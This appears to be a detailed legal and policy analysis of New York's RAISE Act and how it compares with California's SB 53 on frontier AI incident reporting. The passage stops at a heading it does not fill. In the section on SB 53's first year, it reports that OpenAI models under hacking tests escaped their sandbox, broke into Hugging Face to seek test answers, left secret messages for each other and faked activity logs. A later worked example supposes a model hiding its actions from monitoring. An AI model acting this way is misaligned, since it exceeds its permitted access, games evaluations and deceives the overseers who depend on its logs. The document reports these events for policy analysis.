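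The week of the proposal, a super PAC called Leading the Future began running an advertisement against Bores, by then a candidate for Congress. (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates.) Its funders included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it had pledged $100 million for the midterm elections. Because the primary was still many months away, Lapowsky suggested that the advertisement was partly meant for Hochul. A source who had read the draft guessed that the super PAC had scared Hochul.

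On the other side, Bores held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had delayed the bill to collect money from both sides. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that donations had no effect on government decisions.

None of this proves that lobbying produced the proposal. The events were close together in time and the proposal resembled what the industry had asked for, but the claims about Hochul's motives come from unnamed people on the losing side of the argument. According to Lapowsky's sources, Tech:NYC had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and the governor's draft ignored those preferences. That fits poorly with the idea that she simply did what the industry asked. Tech:NYC declined to comment.

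### The case for matching California and the case against

Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, made the main argument for the proposal. Congress had not acted, and if New York adopted a framework similar to California's, she told City & State, "then we've just created a national standard". Companies would have one set of rules to learn.

Another argument for copying SB 53 was defensive. President Trump was moving to block state AI laws by executive order, and supporters of federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, complained of a patchwork of conflicting rules. That complaint is harder to make when the largest states agree. MultiState (2025) had suggested in the fall that coordination between California and New York could strengthen both laws against such challenges.

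Opponents replied that a national standard would also be hard to exceed. One of Lapowsky's sources said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would suddenly become the ceiling. Dayen thought the rewrite might make Trump's effort unnecessary, because the industry would get weak rules from the states themselves. Lapowsky compared the plan with the industry's campaign for similar privacy laws in many states. Copying a privacy law at least gives another state's residents rights they would otherwise lack, while copying SB 53 would mostly repeat duties that the same few companies already had.

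But uniformity helps more with some provisions than with others. A company that faces two deadlines can meet both by working to the shorter one, though it has to work faster. Two definitions are more trouble, because its lawyers must analyze each incident twice and may reach different answers. New York ended up with California's definition and a shorter deadline, and the compliance cost seems to have been small. In February 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, judged that developers were not yet facing the substantial extra burden that advocates of preemption had predicted. This supports the case for similar laws but also suggests that New York did not need an exact copy.

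SB 53 contains another route to a common standard. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule that developers can follow in place of California's reporting duty, as long as the federal requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. A company could then deal with a single system without any loss of protection. This requires a suitable federal rule, and as of the fall of 2026 the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law.

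Copying California's definition brings any mistake in it to New York. Illinois uses the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena, so one gap can leave the authorities in all three states uninformed.

### SB 53's reporting in its first year

An incident in July 2026 exposed such a gap. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. It ran the models in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. KQED reports that, by OpenAI's account, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI disclosed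 its part five days later.

California did not require that disclosure, according to state officials. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later said SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

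Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception branch could have applied. KQED wrote that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the text supports their reading, because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer and this one was designed to elicit hacking. They were less sure that the models had deceived OpenAI, because in July the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide their actions. They thought the hardest condition to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk.

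Some of the missing facts emerged after Snow spoke. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI research group, published an investigation based on limited access to OpenAI's records. They found that the models had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The faked logs make the case for deception much stronger, but they do not settle whether the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased. A company could still have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to report.

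The number of reports California has received is not public. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the office has received no reports, there may have been no qualifying incidents, or companies may have failed to report them. The law provides no routine audit that would show which. The office's first annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed is due on January 1, 2027, the day New York's law takes effect.

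California may not keep its definition for long. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom responded to the escapes in September with an order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on SB 53 published in November, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) urged California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Eight days later, Newsom's office released recommendations that include expanded incident reporting, independent safety testing and state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

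Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). New York's version of the definition takes effect the same month, and the New York Legislature would have to amend it to match any change California makes.

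## From the December 2025 signing to the March 2026 amendment

Hochul signed the June 2025 bill on December 19, after ten days of negotiation over her proposal to replace it with California's SB 53. She gave up the 15-day reporting deadline in her proposal but kept most of the proposal's text, and the sponsors gave up their ban on deploying dangerous models. Eight days before the signing, President Trump had signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

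### The terms Hochul announced

Hochul described the agreement in her approval memorandum and in a press release. Her objection in the memorandum was that the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail. She then listed the agreed changes, in a passage that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes:

- developers would publish AI frameworks "with standardized criteria to promote transparency";
- they would report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred;
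- a report on a model that an unaffiliated third party had modified could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge;
- a new office would receive the reports.

According to the summary of the press release in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office would be part of DFS, and the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

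Hochul's objection had some basis. The June 2025 bill required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risk without explaining either word. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, also criticized the bill for not setting a minimum for how much an incident had to increase risk to be reportable. He thought the replacement gave companies "a bit more certainty" about what to report. The replacement also lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover.

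But a lack of detail does not explain all the changes. The fines in the June 2025 bill were specific, and Hochul still wanted them lower. The agreement also removed the ban that depended on the term "unreasonable risk" rather than defining the term. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that the duties to install safeguards and to hold back a model without them were "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks. The "certain clarifications" in the memorandum therefore included a change in the law's purpose.

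### What each side gained and lost

The sponsors won back other provisions besides the 72-hour deadline. Companies would also have to report when they reasonably believed an incident had occurred, while Hochul's draft had covered only definite incidents, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*. The maximum fine for repeat violations rose to $3 million, although Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million. Developers would pay fees to fund the new office, which would have broader power to write regulations than California's law gives its own agency.

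The sponsors also changed the wording of the duty to publish a framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" various risks and safety practices, while New York's version requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A page of general principles could satisfy the California wording, but the Attorney General has a better argument that it would not satisfy New York's. Atleson doubted that "in detail" would change what companies publish.

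Besides the deployment ban, the sponsors lost the test based on computing costs. City & State noted that this test would also have covered Chinese companies, which generally have lower revenues. The revenue test that replaced it may exempt them from the heavier duties, though not from incident reporting.

The final law omits two other provisions of the June 2025 bill. In the New York State Senate's print, the bill let the Attorney General see a company's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. It also made companies keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Under the final law, a company must keep the unredacted version of what it publishes for five years, but the law does not give the Attorney General a right to see it on request. This could make it harder for her to check a framework against what the company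 did.

### How the sponsors, companies and critics judged the agreement

Gounardes told City & State that he and his colleagues had fought off an attempt by technology and venture capital firms to write their own safety law. He called the result "the strongest law in the country". Bores made the more limited claim that the agreement improved on California's law, SB 53, and showed that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The deadline, the fines and the new office support Bores's claim, but Gounardes's is harder to defend because SB 53 protects whistleblowers and New York's law does not. Marian Waldmann Agarwal, a partner at Morrison Foerster, called this a big distinction between the two laws and said such protections matter most when a company may not be forthcoming with its reports.

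Hochul emphasized the law's similarity to California's instead. In her press release, quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), she said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Tech:NYC (2025) also welcomed the similarity, calling alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Andrews' *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, preferred a single federal standard but called the combination of the two states' laws "a big step in the right direction".

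Anthropic gave its support even though its co-founder Jack Clark had criticized the June 2025 bill for its broad definition of an incident and its short deadline. The agreement narrowed the definition but kept the deadline, which suggests that the definition was the more serious problem for the company, though Anthropic may simply have valued having similar laws in two large states.

Others thought the agreement had achieved too little. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, praised both states' laws but told Andrews they should be "the starting point, not the finish line". Berman and Oberfield judged that New York had not gone substantively further than California. By contrast, Bradford Newman, a partner at the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that the two laws were "perfect examples" of why federal law should override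 state AI laws. Even after the amendment became law, the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), described it as another unique state standard, largely because of the 72-hour deadline.

### Signed, announced and enacted

Many reports in December described the agreed terms as if Hochul had signed them into law. Axios, for example, reported that the act imposed fines of up to $1 million and $3 million, but legislators did not introduce a bill containing those figures until January 6.

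| | Signed on December 19, 2025 | Announced the same day | Enacted on March 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to report | Safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Who reports | Large developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Who receives the report | Attorney General and the homeland security division | New office in DFS | New office in DFS |
| Maximum fine, first and repeat violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million | $1 million and $3 million |
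| Ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Effective date | Ninetieth day after becoming law (March 19, 2026) | January 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

The sponsors' statement added to the confusion by describing the agreed terms under the June 2025 bill's numbers. Andrews wrote of "the final text approved by Hochul", but no final text was yet before the Legislature. Berman and Oberfield told lawyers to expect $1 million penalties in the spring, combining the agreed fines with the signed bill's effective date, a combination found in no version of the law. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) gave the correct agreed date but reported that developers would be liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events that their systems enabled. Under both texts, companies are penalized for breaking the law's rules, and a destructive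 event is not in itself a violation.

Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis mixed provisions from three versions: the spending threshold from the signed bill, the fines from the agreement, and an annual independent audit that the sponsors had removed in June, before either house voted. The firm later added an update at the top explaining that Hochul had agreed to substantial amendments. Morrison Foerster noted on January 5 that the agreed revisions were not yet part of the enacted text.

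A developer that relied on the news reports might have concluded that it had a year to prepare and faced modest fines. If the Legislature had failed to act, the developer would have had three months to prepare, been subject to a deployment ban and faced potential fines ten times as large. Atleson advised companies to keep complying with California's law, watch the Legislature and prepare for the signed text only if the amendment seemed likely to fail. Borgia expected most companies to do little about the signed text because it was likely to change.

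### Where the memorandum and the final law differ

Hochul said in both the memorandum and the press release that the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred. The final law, in the New York State Senate's text, also keeps the second trigger from the June 2025 bill, which starts the 72 hours when the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

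This trigger was probably part of the agreement from the start. In their signing-day statement, published by the New York State Senate, the sponsors said that developers would have to report whenever they "reasonably believe" an incident has occurred, and City & State listed this among the sponsors' gains. Hochul's summary seems to have left it out. Lawyers who relied on that summary could have told their clients that the deadline was more flexible than it would be.

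By contrast, Hochul announced the clause about modified models, but it does not appear in S8828. It would have mattered most to developers of open models. If someone else removed a model's safety training and the altered model then helped cause a disaster, the original developer might learn of the disaster from the news and have no way of finding out what had been changed. The clause would have assured the developer that it could say in its report that it did not know. Hochul also wrote of an incident report, "if any", which left open whether the developer had to report such an incident.

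Under the final law, a developer can still admit in a report what it does not know, because the law sets only the report's minimum contents. The law no longer says explicitly that such a report is acceptable, though the new office could restore that assurance by regulation. The law also does not specify whether a model still counts as the original developer's after someone else has altered it. A developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", so it could argue that a heavily modified copy is no longer one of them.

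Berman and Oberfield read the clause more broadly, as letting companies limit their liability by separating what they controlled from what third parties did. Hochul's wording covered only what the company knew. The final law lets a large frontier developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, but the June 2025 bill already contained nearly the same provision, so it was not a concession from the December talks.

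Loring thought the clause did too little in any case, because it did not help with incidents that are hard to diagnose in three days. A company facing such an incident may get the facts wrong if it reports early or miss the deadline if it waits. Loring saw no protection for a good-faith preliminary report that later needs correcting. The final law partly addresses this by allowing amended reports. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A company must still decide within three days whether the facts support a reasonable belief, and neither provision excuses a late report.

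### The amendment's passage and the eight-day gap

The Senate passed the amendment in less than three weeks, but the Assembly took six more. According to the log copied by BillSponsor, S8828 went to the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee on January 28. On February 25 the Assembly substituted S8828 for its own version, A9449, so that both houses would pass the same bill, and it passed S8828 on March 11. The bill reached Hochul on March 20, and she signed it a week later.

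By then, the signed text's effective date of March 19 had passed. Hochul could not have signed the amendment in time, because it reached her the day after that date. If she had received it on the day the Assembly passed it and taken the same seven days, she would have signed it on March 18.

The June 2025 bill was most likely in force from March 19 until Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, because nothing in the amendment makes its change to the effective date retroactive. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force* records the original text as taking effect on March 19. During those eight days, large developers would have had to obey both the original bill's reporting duty and its deployment ban.

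No enforcement action from those days appears to be public. Incident reports might have stayed private, but a lawsuit would probably have attracted attention. The lack of enforcement is unsurprising. While the amendment was in committee, Atleson called the signed version a placeholder and said he did not think anybody in state government was "treating that date as real". On March 17, two days before the signed text took effect, *New York Enacts A New AI Transparency Law* (Deschamps Marquis, 2026) gave the effective date as January 1, 2027.

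Section 3 of the amendment changes the December law's effective date from "the ninetieth day after it shall have become a law" to "January 1, 2027". Section 5 makes that change effective immediately, while the repeal of the old article and the creation of the new one take effect on the same date as the December law. If Hochul had signed the amendment before March 19, the old article would never have operated, because it would have been due to start on January 1, 2027, the same day as its repeal.

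Hochul signed the amendment after the old article had taken effect, so section 3 postponed the start of a law already in force. A court would probably read section 3 as suspending the old article until its repeal in January. On this reading, the RAISE Act has imposed no duty to report AI safety incidents since March 27, 2026, and will impose none until the new article takes effect. One could argue that a law can take effect only once, in which case the old article might remain in force until its repeal, or the new article might have replaced it as soon as Hochul signed, but either result would defeat the purpose of changing the date. Wiley's analysis and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), both published after the signing, give January 1, 2027 as the effective date and do not mention the gap.

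## The 72-hour reporting duty in the final law

Section 1422 of the final law contains the duty to report incidents and the rules for handling the reports. Most of its wording comes from California's SB 53, but the deadline and one of the two events that trigger it come from New York's June 2025 bill. The table below compares the three texts, using the official text in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the Senate's print of the June bill, and the copy of SB 53's reporting section on the legal research site Counsel Stack.

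| | June 2025 bill | SB 53 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Large developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Ordinary deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts it | Learning of the incident, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Discovering the incident | A determination, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate rule | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
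| Items in a report | Three | Four | Four |
| Amended reports | No provision | Optional | Optional |
| Models below the computing threshold | Some distilled models covered | Voluntary reports encouraged | No provision |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | None | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule DIGIT accepts |
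| Exemption from public records law | No provision | Yes | Yes |

### Who must report

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents "regardless of annual revenue", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A well-funded laboratory with few customers has the same duty as Google, although the Attorney General can seek fines only from large frontier developers. One passage of Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) describes the duty as applying to "large developers", which is narrower than the law's text. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies have no duty to report if they only use other developers' models or build products on them. If a hospital licenses a model and loses control of it, only the model's developer must report.

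The June 2025 bill covered fewer companies. It counted a model as a frontier model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. As computing gets cheaper, a training run of that size may cost less than $100 million, and the June bill would not have covered the resulting model. The final law has no minimum cost. It also exempts academic research only at colleges and universities in New York State, while the June bill exempted accredited institutions anywhere.

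But the June bill covered more kinds of model, including a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The final law has no separate rule for distilled models, so it covers them only if they pass 10^26 computing operations. That total probably excludes the operations used to train the larger model, because it includes only the original training and later modifications of the same model, and distillation normally produces a new, smaller one.

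SB 53 has the same gap but encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, which New York's law does not. A developer could still voluntarily report an incident involving a distilled model to DIGIT, but it might hesitate because the report might not be protected from public records requests. The law protects reports of a "critical safety incident," which must involve a frontier model.

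### What starts the 72 hours

The 72 hours start when the developer either makes a "determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The first trigger replaced the June bill's "learning of" an incident, and the second is almost word for word as it was in that bill.

If the engineer on duty sees that a model has escaped its controls and injured someone, the company has probably learned of the incident too, because the law ordinarily treats employers as knowing what their employees learn in their work. But a determination is a decision, and the company can choose when to make it. The final law does not specify who must make the determination or how formal it has to be, so a company could leave it to a committee that meets once a week.

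The reasonable-belief trigger limits this freedom because it depends on the facts the company has, regardless of what the company has concluded from them. New York's rule for its own local governments is slightly weaker. Since July 2025, municipalities and public authorities have had to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, starting when the body "reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Municipal Law Section 995-B* (2025). Unlike an AI developer, a town that had the evidence but had not yet drawn the conclusion could argue that its 72 hours had not started.

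It may still be hard to establish exactly when the facts became sufficient. One employee may know that a model evaded its controls while another knows that a customer was hurt. The law does not specify whether the company has "learned" both facts before anyone connects them. The Attorney General would also judge this afterward, when the connection looks obvious. A determination is easier to date because minutes or an email will usually record it.

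The final law keeps the wording of the reasonable-belief trigger, but the 72-hour period will often start later than under the June bill. This is because the belief must now concern a critical safety incident, which in most cases requires that someone has already been harmed.

### A worked example

Suppose that on Tuesday, January 5, 2027, at 15:00, engineers finish reading logs from a model's ordinary work and find that the model hid its actions from the company's monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. These facts support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. A review committee meets on Friday at 10:00 and formally determines that an incident has occurred.

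| Rule | Starting point | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York, reasonable belief | Tuesday, January 5, 15:00 | Friday, January 8, 15:00 |
| New York, determination | Friday, January 8, 10:00 | Monday, January 11, 10:00 |
| California, if discovery was on Tuesday | January 5 | Wednesday, January 20 |
| California, if discovery was on Friday | January 8 | Saturday, January 23 |

The committee decides five hours before the first New York deadline. The second deadline is 67 hours after the first because the committee decides 67 hours after the engineers' findings. If the committee had taken another week, the second deadline would have been a week later.

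California's deadline is at least 12 days after New York's first one. A bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in Congress in June 2026 would set a deadline between the two, giving companies seven days from discovery to notify the Commerce Department, according to the business news site PYMNTS. That deadline would be January 12 or 15 here. DIGIT may let developers meet New York's duty by following a designated federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent and sending DIGIT copies of their reports. But Davis Polk found in May 2026 that no federal incident-reporting standard existed to designate.

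### The earlier deadline or a choice

The developer in the example must report by Friday or may wait until Monday, depending on how the "or" between the two triggers is read. The June bill had the same ambiguity, but the final law gives companies somewhat better arguments for treating the "or" as a choice. Section 1428 of S8828, on renewing a developer's registration with the state, uses the phrase "whichever occurs earlier". A company could argue that the drafters would have used similar words in section 1422 if they had wanted the earlier date to govern. It could add that Hochul's approval memorandum mentioned only the determination, and that a court should resolve doubts in the company's favor because the law imposes fines.

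The case for the earlier deadline is still stronger. As with the June bill, if a company could choose either deadline, the reasonable-belief trigger would have no effect, and the company could delay its report by delaying its determination. That would defeat the Legislature's stated purpose of informing the authorities promptly and contradict the sponsors' account of the agreement.

One weakness of this reading is that the determination trigger would rarely matter, because the facts that justify a determination will normally have supported a reasonable belief first. It would matter mainly when a cautious company declares an incident on weak evidence. But a rarely used trigger is easier to accept than the alternative reading, which would let the company postpone its deadline at will, so a court would probably hold the developer to Friday.

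DIGIT can settle the question by regulation. Until it does, a report filed by Friday at 15:00 would be on time under either reading. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* gave only the determination as the starting point for the 72 hours, so a developer that relied on it might file on Monday and be almost three days late.

### The 24-hour rule

The final law copies SB 53's emergency rule. If a developer discovers that a critical safety incident has put anyone in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

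The June 2025 bill had no separate trigger for imminent threats, although some reports said it did. Its only deadline was 72 hours, even when lives were in immediate danger. The law firm Alston & Bird compared California's SB 53 with the text Hochul signed in December and correctly placed the 24-hour rule only in SB 53. New York needs such a rule more now that ordinary reports go to a financial regulator. Under the June bill, the recipients included the state's homeland security and emergency services division.

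A developer that makes the 24-hour disclosure must still make the 72-hour report to DIGIT. The law makes the 72-hour duty "subject to" the emergency rule, but the two disclosures go to different places, and the emergency rule does not excuse the developer from the ordinary report. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* also treats them as separate duties. Davis Polk writes that the timeline "is reduced to 24 hours" in an emergency, which could suggest a single report with a shorter deadline. Suppose the developer in the example discovers on Wednesday at 09:00 that the model has tampered with the controls of a chemical plant and that workers there are in danger. It must tell an appropriate authority by Thursday at 09:00 and still report to DIGIT by Friday at 15:00.

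The emergency rule is harder to trigger than the ordinary one because it applies only when the developer "discovers" the danger. A company with unconfirmed suspicions could argue that the 24 hours had not begun, as it could with California's 15 days. The rule ends with the words "and as required by law", which New York copied from California. They may mean that the developer must also follow any other law on how to notify the authority. A company might instead argue that it must disclose only what some other law already requires, but under that reading the rule would add almost nothing.

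### What a report contains

The final law directs DIGIT to set up a mechanism for developers and the public to report incidents. Each report must include the three items from the June bill (the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description). It must also say whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model, a requirement taken from SB 53.

According to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), developers often run more advanced models internally than the ones they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The final law does not require developers to publish a transparency report on a model until they make it available to others. Smaller developers also do not have to send summaries of internal risk to DIGIT, so the state may first learn of one of their internal models from an incident report.

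The final law gives members of the public a way to report incidents, which the June bill did not. As in California, the office does not have to review these reports. An employee who thinks a company is hiding an incident could use the public channel, but the RAISE Act itself offers no whistleblower protection.

A municipality reporting a cybersecurity incident must indicate on its form whether it wants advice or technical help from the state, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting of cybersecurity incidents*. The AI form lacks this useful item. Large AI companies may know far more about their models than any state office, but a small frontier developer dealing with a theft might well want help.

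### Amended reports and the problem of thin ones

A developer that learns more after filing its first report "may file an amended report". The June bill had no such provision. Amending is optional and has no deadline, so a developer that later discovers an incident was much worse than it first reported has no express duty to tell DIGIT. The law's ban on misleading statements does not clearly create that duty either, because it has a good-faith exemption.

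Critics often object that 72-hour deadlines produce thin or inaccurate reports. According to PYMNTS's *Industry Groups Push Back Against Federal Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, the Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange, which advises on health information technology, raised this objection to a proposed federal rule on cyber incidents. It supported the rule's purpose but argued that healthcare organizations might not have time to assess an incident accurately without compromising their response. AI developers could make the same complaint. Davis Wright Tremaine advises them to make sure their internal procedures can distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time.

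The final law requires little at this stage. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that a reportable incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has, not when the first strange entry appears in a log. By then the developer should be able to give the date and the reasons the event qualifies, and it does not have to know the cause. An early report with gaps can also be more useful than a complete one two weeks later if the model is still running or other companies depend on the same faulty software.

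This is a good defense of the first report, but it depends on a fuller account following, which the law does not require. A developer whose lawyers prefer to write as little as possible can file a paragraph on the third day and nothing after that. Under California's rule, a company has time to investigate before it files, so its only report may contain more. New York could get both an early warning and a full account if DIGIT required a second report. Section 1429 of S8828 expressly allows DIGIT to consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information".

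### Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use

Incident reports will reveal little about dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. The final law partly makes up for this with a separate duty for large frontier developers only. Every three months, they must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why a regulator would want these summaries. According to Narayan, most of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. The June 2025 bill did not require quarterly summaries, but it defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model. On a plain reading, a developer therefore had to publish a safety protocol before using a new model for everyday work. The final law replaced some of that public information with confidential summaries.

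A developer that wants to submit summaries on a schedule other than every three months must ask in writing and get DIGIT's agreement. In California, the developer can set another reasonable schedule itself. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that large developers consider asking New York to let them submit summaries less often. DIGIT has good reason to be careful with such requests, because a developer may train and start using a new model within months.

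As in California, a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarize. Its published framework must still describe in detail how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer decides how much to promise in the framework, but if it promises an assessment before employees use a model widely, skipping that assessment breaks the law.

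### Confidential reports

Section 1422 exempts incident reports from New York's Freedom of Information Law, which gives the public a right to request state records. The exemption also covers copies that DIGIT passes to other government bodies. The section does not expressly forbid DIGIT from warning people about an incident, and a developer can still publish its own account.

The public records exemption for the quarterly summaries appears to cite the wrong section. It covers assessments of internal risk "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. The error probably came from California's law, where the exemption correctly refers to a different section that contains the duty. New York's drafters seem to have moved the duty and kept the old reference. IRMI, an insurance and risk management publisher, repeats the reference without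 comment in its description of the law. Someone requesting the summaries could argue that the exemption does not cover these documents. A court would probably reject that argument, because section 1421 does not require developers to send the state any such reports, so the exemption would protect nothing if read literally. The Legislature could remove the doubt by correcting the section number.

New York also gives DIGIT more freedom to share reports than SB 53 gives California's officials, who must "strongly consider" the risks to security and trade secrets before passing on an incident report. DIGIT "may consider" those risks. New York's sharing rule also covers the quarterly summaries, which California's does not mention. However, New York cannot exempt a document from another government's disclosure laws, so DIGIT would need to know how a federal agency or another state would protect a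 report before sending it. Narayan proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states.

New York protects the summaries inside the office a little less strictly than California does. DIGIT must take "all reasonable precautions" to restrict access to authorized staff, while California requires "all necessary" precautions and a specific need to know.

Companies will probably be more candid about how a model got past its controls if rivals, journalists and people planning to sue cannot request the reports. Publishing the details in the first days after an incident could also help others exploit the same weakness. New York similarly exempts local governments' cybersecurity reports from disclosure.

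But the exemption does not keep reports from the Attorney General, who may be the reader a company fears most, so a company worried about a fine still has a reason to write cautiously. Meanwhile, the public loses a way to find out which companies have had serious incidents and whether the state acted on them. People who use a model, or live near a facility that depends on it, have an interest in knowing whether it recently caused a death, but they will not be able to identify the model from an anonymized annual report.

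The argument for secrecy weakens once the developer has fixed the fault. A law could therefore require reports to be released after a fixed period, with sensitive technical details removed. Section 1422 sets no end date for the exemption, so a report about an incident in January 2027 could remain closed to public requests long after the model is retired.

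## Penalties and the Attorney General's enforcement

A large frontier developer that misses the 72-hour deadline can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. Under the bill Gounardes introduced in March 2025, the maximum depended on how much the company had spent on computing and would have been many times higher for the biggest developers.

### From a share of computing costs to a fixed sum

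The New York State Senate's March print set the maximum fine at 5% of the total computing cost of training the developer's frontier models, or 15% for later violations. Developers had to calculate this cost at average market prices for cloud computing, so a company could not have lowered its maximum by training on its own cheaper chips. The stricter California bill that preceded SB 53 had a similar formula, with penalties of up to 10% and 30% of computing costs, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank.

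The sponsors replaced percentage-based penalties with fixed sums before the June vote, and the December agreement cut those sums by 90%. California's maximum penalty also fell by 90%. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the cut from $10 million to $1 million among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

| | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation | Injunction clause for the Attorney General |
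|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 bill | 5% of total computing cost | 15% of total computing cost | Yes |
| June 2025 bill | $10 million | $30 million | Yes |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | No |
| Final law | $1 million | $3 million | No |

For a developer with $1 billion in computing costs, the March formula gives maximum fines of $50 million (5%) and $150 million (15%). For a developer with $200 million in computing costs, it gives $10 million and $30 million, the same as the June maximums. The June bill therefore raised the maximums for developers that had spent less than $200 million and lowered them for those that had spent more.

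| Total computing cost | March 2025 bill | June 2025 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million / $15 million | $10 million / $30 million | $1 million / $3 million |
| $200 million | $10 million / $30 million | $10 million / $30 million | $1 million / $3 million |
| $1 billion | $50 million / $150 million | $10 million / $30 million | $1 million / $3 million |

AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* put the possible fines under the percentages at $5 million to $15 million. Those figures are right only for a developer just above the bill's $100 million spending threshold. The maximum under the March formula would have risen with each expensive training run, while the final law's maximums will stay the same until the Legislature changes them.

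The $1 million and $3 million penalties are small next to the revenue of any company that could owe them. Even for a company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold, $1 million is less than 18 hours of revenue and $3 million is a little over two days of revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million about every half hour.

### What the Attorney General can sue over

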